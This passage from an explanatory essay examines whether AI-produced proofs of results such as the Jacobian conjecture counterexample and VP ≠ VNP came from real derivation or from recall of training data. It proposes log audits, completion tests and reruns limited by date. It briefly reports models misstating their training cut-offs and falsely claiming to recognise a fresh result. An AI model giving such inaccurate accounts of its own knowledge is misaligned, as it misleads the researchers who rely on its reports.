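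At 1,500 tokens a page, the agents' logs would fill about 87 million pages, too many for people to read. But a program could find the first mention of each key step and what the agent had read just before it. The logs should also list every page the agents opened in the cached web. If the pulses emerged from failed attempts to repair a vortex, that would look like derivation. Recall would be more plausible if an agent proposed the complete construction at once, with no source in view.

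OpenAI could also have an independent auditor search its training data for the drafts. The pair would give the auditor their dated files, and the auditor would look for long matching passages and unusual formulas. If the auditor finds no match, the model probably didn't train on their text, but it might still have trained on summaries or rewritten versions.

A completion test on the drafts would be cheaper, and it could work much better here than it does for published proofs. A tester would show the internal model the first part of an unpublished passage and measure the probability it gives to the rest, leaving out anything that follows from published papers. The tester would then do the same with passages the pair wrote on the same subject after OpenAI had saved that version of the model, which it can't have seen. If the model predicts the older drafts much better, it has probably trained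 on them. If it doesn't, that would be weak evidence that it hasn't, as it was for Qwen's chat models.

Showing that the model had trained on the drafts wouldn't show that they made a difference. To test that, OpenAI would need to rerun the search with a model that had never seen them. The cleanest comparison would be a copy trained the same way on the same data, minus the pair's sessions. That would be very expensive, and Bubeck put the computing cost of the September effort alone at several million dollars. A version saved before the pair started using Codex would be cheaper. If it succeeded, that would show that a model could find the proof without the drafts, but it would also be weaker at mathematics, so a failure would prove little. In either case, OpenAI would have to restrict the cached web to pages from before 7 September so that the agents couldn't read the published proofs.

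OpenAI could save most of the cost by repeating only the start of the search. It could ask each model a few hundred times for the most promising strategy and count how often it proposes pulses that support a collapsing vortex. If the model with the drafts did so in 30 of 200 attempts and the copy without them in 28, the drafts can't have mattered much for the choice of strategy. If the counts were 30 and 2, the drafts probably did matter. A third set of attempts, with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers removed from the cached web, would give some idea of how much the agents relied on those papers.

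## Dated models and second discoveries: the Jacobian conjecture and VP ≠ VNP

OpenAI holds most of the records that could settle the Navier–Stokes dispute, but outsiders can check an AI proof in two ways without them. They can compare the model's knowledge cut-off with the date of every known solution, since a model can't recall a text written after its training. They can also see whether another company's system reaches the same result independently.

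A training cut-off earlier than a solution's publication date does not fully rule out recall. A model with web search can read pages published after its cut-off, and an unpublished draft may be much older than the published solution. Developers also keep training a model after it has learned from its main body of text, and outsiders have to trust the cut-off date they report.

The check worked well for Erdős problem 935, where van Doorn had posted the matching construction after the base model's cut-off. It doesn't help when the model's solution is the first known one, as with the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. Any cut-off then comes before every known solution, but that doesn't rule out an unknown one.

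### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. The Jacobian determinant, a formula built from the map's derivatives, measures how the map stretches a small region around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, nearby inputs have different outputs, so the map can be reversed locally. The conjecture states that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

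On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample for n = 3 that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5:

$$\begin{aligned}F(x,y,z)=\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ &y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ &2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big).\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). One of them is (0, 0, −1/4). The other two both have z = 13/2, with x = 1 and y = −3/2 at one and the opposite signs for x and y at the other. At these two points, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first polynomial equals −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The determinant takes longer to work out, but only requires ordinary calculus.

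Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said the result had passed a Lean check by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and extended it to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

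In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao explains why he thinks it highly unlikely that the model found the map by trying polynomials until one worked. The map has degree 7, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18 and 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. The map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, to adjust.

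This argument counts against luck but not against recall, because a model that had memorized the formula wouldn't need to search. It also suggests that whoever or whatever first found the map used some structure.

Mathematicians have since found such a structure. In Tao's version, we multiply a linear polynomial in s and t by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial we started with, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if we change the cubic only slightly, we can still tell which factor was which, provided that the two original polynomials had no root in common. After fixing their scale, we can therefore reverse the multiplication locally but not globally. Tao then restricts it to pairs that three free coordinates can describe, and the result is Fable's map up to trivial changes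 of variable. In these terms, the three points above share the cubic

$$s^2t-\tfrac14t^3=t\left(s-\tfrac12t\right)\left(s+\tfrac12t\right),$$

and each point corresponds to one of its linear factors.

This explanation came afterwards, so it doesn't show how the model found the map. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that people can check the result but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Anthropic mentions in a footnote that encouragement in the prompt helped Claude disprove the conjecture. Encouragement contains no mathematics, but asking for a counterexample in three dimensions would have hinted that the conjecture was false and that three dimensions were enough to disprove it.

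Even so, the model is very unlikely to have recalled a complete solution. The counterexample fits in three lines, and anyone who had it could have convinced an expert within an hour. It's hard to imagine someone disproving such a famous conjecture and leaving the formula in an obscure file. It is harder to rule out that the model borrowed an idea, because a paper might have studied the same multiplication of polynomials for another purpose without mentioning the conjecture.

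### Asking a model what it knows

Two days after the announcement, John D. Cook (2026) described in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* how he had asked Claude what most mathematicians believed before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. Cook doesn't say which version of Claude he used, so it may not have been the one that found the map.

We would expect this reply from a model whose training ended before July, but it is weak evidence that the training data contained no solution. A model can't search its training data before it answers. That data probably includes thousands of texts that call the conjecture open, and one draft with a counterexample would hardly change the model's answer about the conjecture's status. The model could also store a formula without connecting it to the conjecture. In the clique problem, GPT-5 apparently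 reproduced Noga Alon's proof without identifying it as his.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model denies knowing of a solution 98% of the time if its training data contained none, and 85% of the time if the data contained a single obscure draft. The likelihood ratio for a denial is 0.85/0.98, or about 0.87. A denial would lower a 50% probability that the draft was in the training data to only 46%.

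A model's claim to recognise the result is also unreliable. In another informal test, a blogger gave the map to fourteen models without web search. One prompt presented it as the user's own discovery, and another attributed it to the user's cat jumping on the keyboard. Given the first prompt, seven models confirmed the counterexample, five wrongly rejected it, and one ran out of space. The last, Claude Opus 4.8, responded as if the counterexample already existed and requested more information. Given the cat story, two other models suggested that the map was a known example or a famous candidate. The map had been public for only days, so the models almost certainly hadn't been trained on it.

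These prompts included the formula, so they mostly tested whether the models could do the algebra. Models may also misreport their own cut-offs. In one reply, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave its cut-off as early 2023, which seems much too early for such a recent model.

### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP in one day

The second check needs a result that two systems found at about the same time. The determinant of a square table of numbers adds some products of its entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large table is fairly easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent is not.

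VP is the class of polynomials that can be computed with relatively few additions and multiplications, and VNP is a class that contains VP and also includes the permanent. Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP. This amounts to saying that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n table grows faster than any fixed power of n.

OpenAI's August result on the permanent had been a far smaller step. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of the full conjecture, and OpenAI released another about four hours later, according to Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Up to constants in the exponents, the two lower bounds are

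$$n^{(\log n)^{1/3}}\ \text{(Anthropic)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n^{(\log n)^{1/4}}\ \text{(OpenAI)}.$$

Both exponents grow with n, so both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power.

Scott Aaronson compared the proofs the next day and wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) that, from what little he understood so far, the techniques looked similar. Both proofs use some highly nontrivial way of compressing a calculation and finish with diagonalization, which builds an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, a long-running programme that had aimed at this problem.

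Lance Fortnow gives more detail about Anthropic's proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof adapts the asymptotic spectrum, Volker Strassen's tool for comparing algebraic objects when many copies of each are combined, to split the problem into two cases, one requiring an argument about matrix rank and the other requiring diagonalization. Fortnow doesn't describe OpenAI's proof. Zhang reports that the two proofs share some ideas and differ at key steps, but doesn't identify those steps or name an expert who made the comparison.

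The shared diagonalization is weak evidence of a common source, because every complexity theorist knows the technique. Compressing the calculation in the same unusual way could be stronger evidence. If both proofs do this, the idea may have come from the same paper, or it may just be the best way to prove the theorem. A specialist would have to read both proofs closely to decide.

The bounds are evidence against simple copying. OpenAI published second but proved the weaker result, and a model rewriting Anthropic's paper would have had no reason to get a worse exponent. The difference in exponents is weaker evidence that the ideas were different, because the same method can give different bounds depending on the choices made along the way.

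### The same running time on the same day

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced another pair of results, both disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on–off switches can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. OpenAI's paper gave a faster method, and Anthropic's paper followed.

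According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both models found their methods on 16 October, and both papers state the same running time,

$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

If the dates the companies gave are right, neither model could have taken its method from the other company's publication, which came ten days later.

The matching formula suggests a similar approach, but not necessarily a common text. It looks too peculiar to be a coincidence, but the method may force it, as with the Chinese contest problem. Two systems that use the same basic approach and balance its parameters as well as they can will get the same rate.

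The matching date is stranger. If the two successes were independent and each was equally likely to fall on any day in a 50-day period, the chance of both falling on the same day would be 1 in 50. But the companies produced hundreds of results that autumn, and people noticed this pair partly because the dates matched. The match is still some reason to suspect that something linked the two attempts, such as a rumour or similar models becoming available at about the same time.

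### How independent are two laboratories?

Rumours can make separate attempts much less independent than they appear. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Every call* that many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the AI companies had turned out to be correct. Such rumours are therefore useful information, and OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes run within about a day of hearing one. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Computational complexity* describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own result amid rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games conjecture.

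How much someone can learn from a rumour depends on the problem. Most specialists presumably expected VP ≠ VNP to be true, so news of a proof would have added only that one was within reach. News that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false would have been a far better hint. More than 800 papers assume the hypothesis or a stronger one, according to a count by Anthropic that Novaknown reports. On Gowers's scale, the advice to look for a faster method would be worth more than one bit, as was the hint for the unit distance problem. There is no evidence on these points for either pair of proofs, so a rumour remains only a possible explanation.

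A second discovery can add little evidence, as an encryption problem from July shows. Two teams submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, and both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. The teams learned of each other that afternoon, according to UCSB Computer Science's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. But Scientific American reports that members of both teams had heard the question at the Simons Institute earlier that month. Each team had put the same recent question to the same model, which is not very different from running the model twice.

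Anthropic and OpenAI use different models, but both companies' models were trained on much of the same published mathematics, so a second discovery can't rule out an idea borrowed from a paper in both training sets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models with a common source produce visibly different proofs 20% of the time, and two that work separately do so 50% of the time. Different proofs then have a likelihood ratio of 0.4 for a common source, and similar proofs have a ratio of 1.6. Someone who started with a 10% probability of a common source would move to about 4% after seeing different proofs, or 15% after seeing similar ones, so neither result would be decisive.

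A second discovery is better evidence against a leak that only one company could have received. If a mathematician described an idea only to ChatGPT, Anthropic's model would not have had it. If Anthropic's model then reached the same proof before publication, the leak wasn't needed to find it. This reasoning doesn't apply when the mathematician uses both companies' tools, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did.

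### Going back to before the discovery

A date-limited rerun would test derivation more directly. Researchers would train a model only on text from before the discovery, switch off web search, give it only the problem statement and run it many times. If it solved the problem, it couldn't have recalled the published solution. An unpublished draft could still be in the training data, although researchers could search for one.

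Dating the text is difficult because a web page from 2020 may include a comment from last week. The researchers would need to use copies saved before the discovery. They would also have to exclude practice problems and solutions written by newer models, which could carry the result into the training data indirectly. The prompt must not hint at the answer either. "Find a counterexample in three dimensions" would be an easier test than "Is this conjecture true?"

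As with a rerun of the Navier–Stokes search, a failure would prove little by itself. If none of 20 runs succeeded, a true success rate of up to about 14% would still be plausible. The researchers could check the model's strength on other theorems proved soon after its cut-off. They could also leave a single paper out of the training data. For the non-sofic group, removing Kun and Thom's 2019 paper would show how much the proof depended on it, which a cut-off date can't show.

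For recent discoveries, researchers may not need to train a new model. The latest published cut-off among the models that Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before the Jacobian counterexample appeared, so those models are already date-limited for that problem when search is off. Token use need not be an obstacle either. According to Novaknown, Anthropic reports that its model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis with 14 million output tokens and no human input. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes would cover more than 9,000 runs of that length.

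Alpöge's August experiment came close to such a rerun. Fable worked without internet access. If it was the version already in use in July, its training ended before OpenAI published its ten proofs, so it could not have recalled them when it solved five of the problems.

Repeated runs suggested a real search on Erdős problem 126. They could also help test for recall on the Jacobian problem, because the same counterexample has infinitely many equivalent forms. Tao's coordinates give a determinant of −1, and Ramos and colleagues get 1 by multiplying the first polynomial by −1/2. If Fable produced the same formula in every run, including the arbitrary constants, that would be a reason to suspect a stored text. It would not be conclusive, though, because models have habits in choosing coordinates.

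Searching the training data would complement a rerun. Outsiders can do this for fully open models such as OLMo, whose developers publish the data, but they would need the companies' help for the closed models that produced these proofs.

A search for the Jacobian counterexample could be unusually thorough, because a program can recognise one without matching its wording. It could extract sets of three polynomials from the data, calculate each set's Jacobian determinant and, where that is constant, look for two points with the same image. This would catch a counterexample written in other letters or coordinates, even if its author hadn't noticed what it disproved, provided the text gave the polynomials explicitly. There is no comparable test for VP ≠ VNP, since a program could collect texts about compressing algebraic calculations, but specialists would have to read them to find out whether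 any contained the decisive step.
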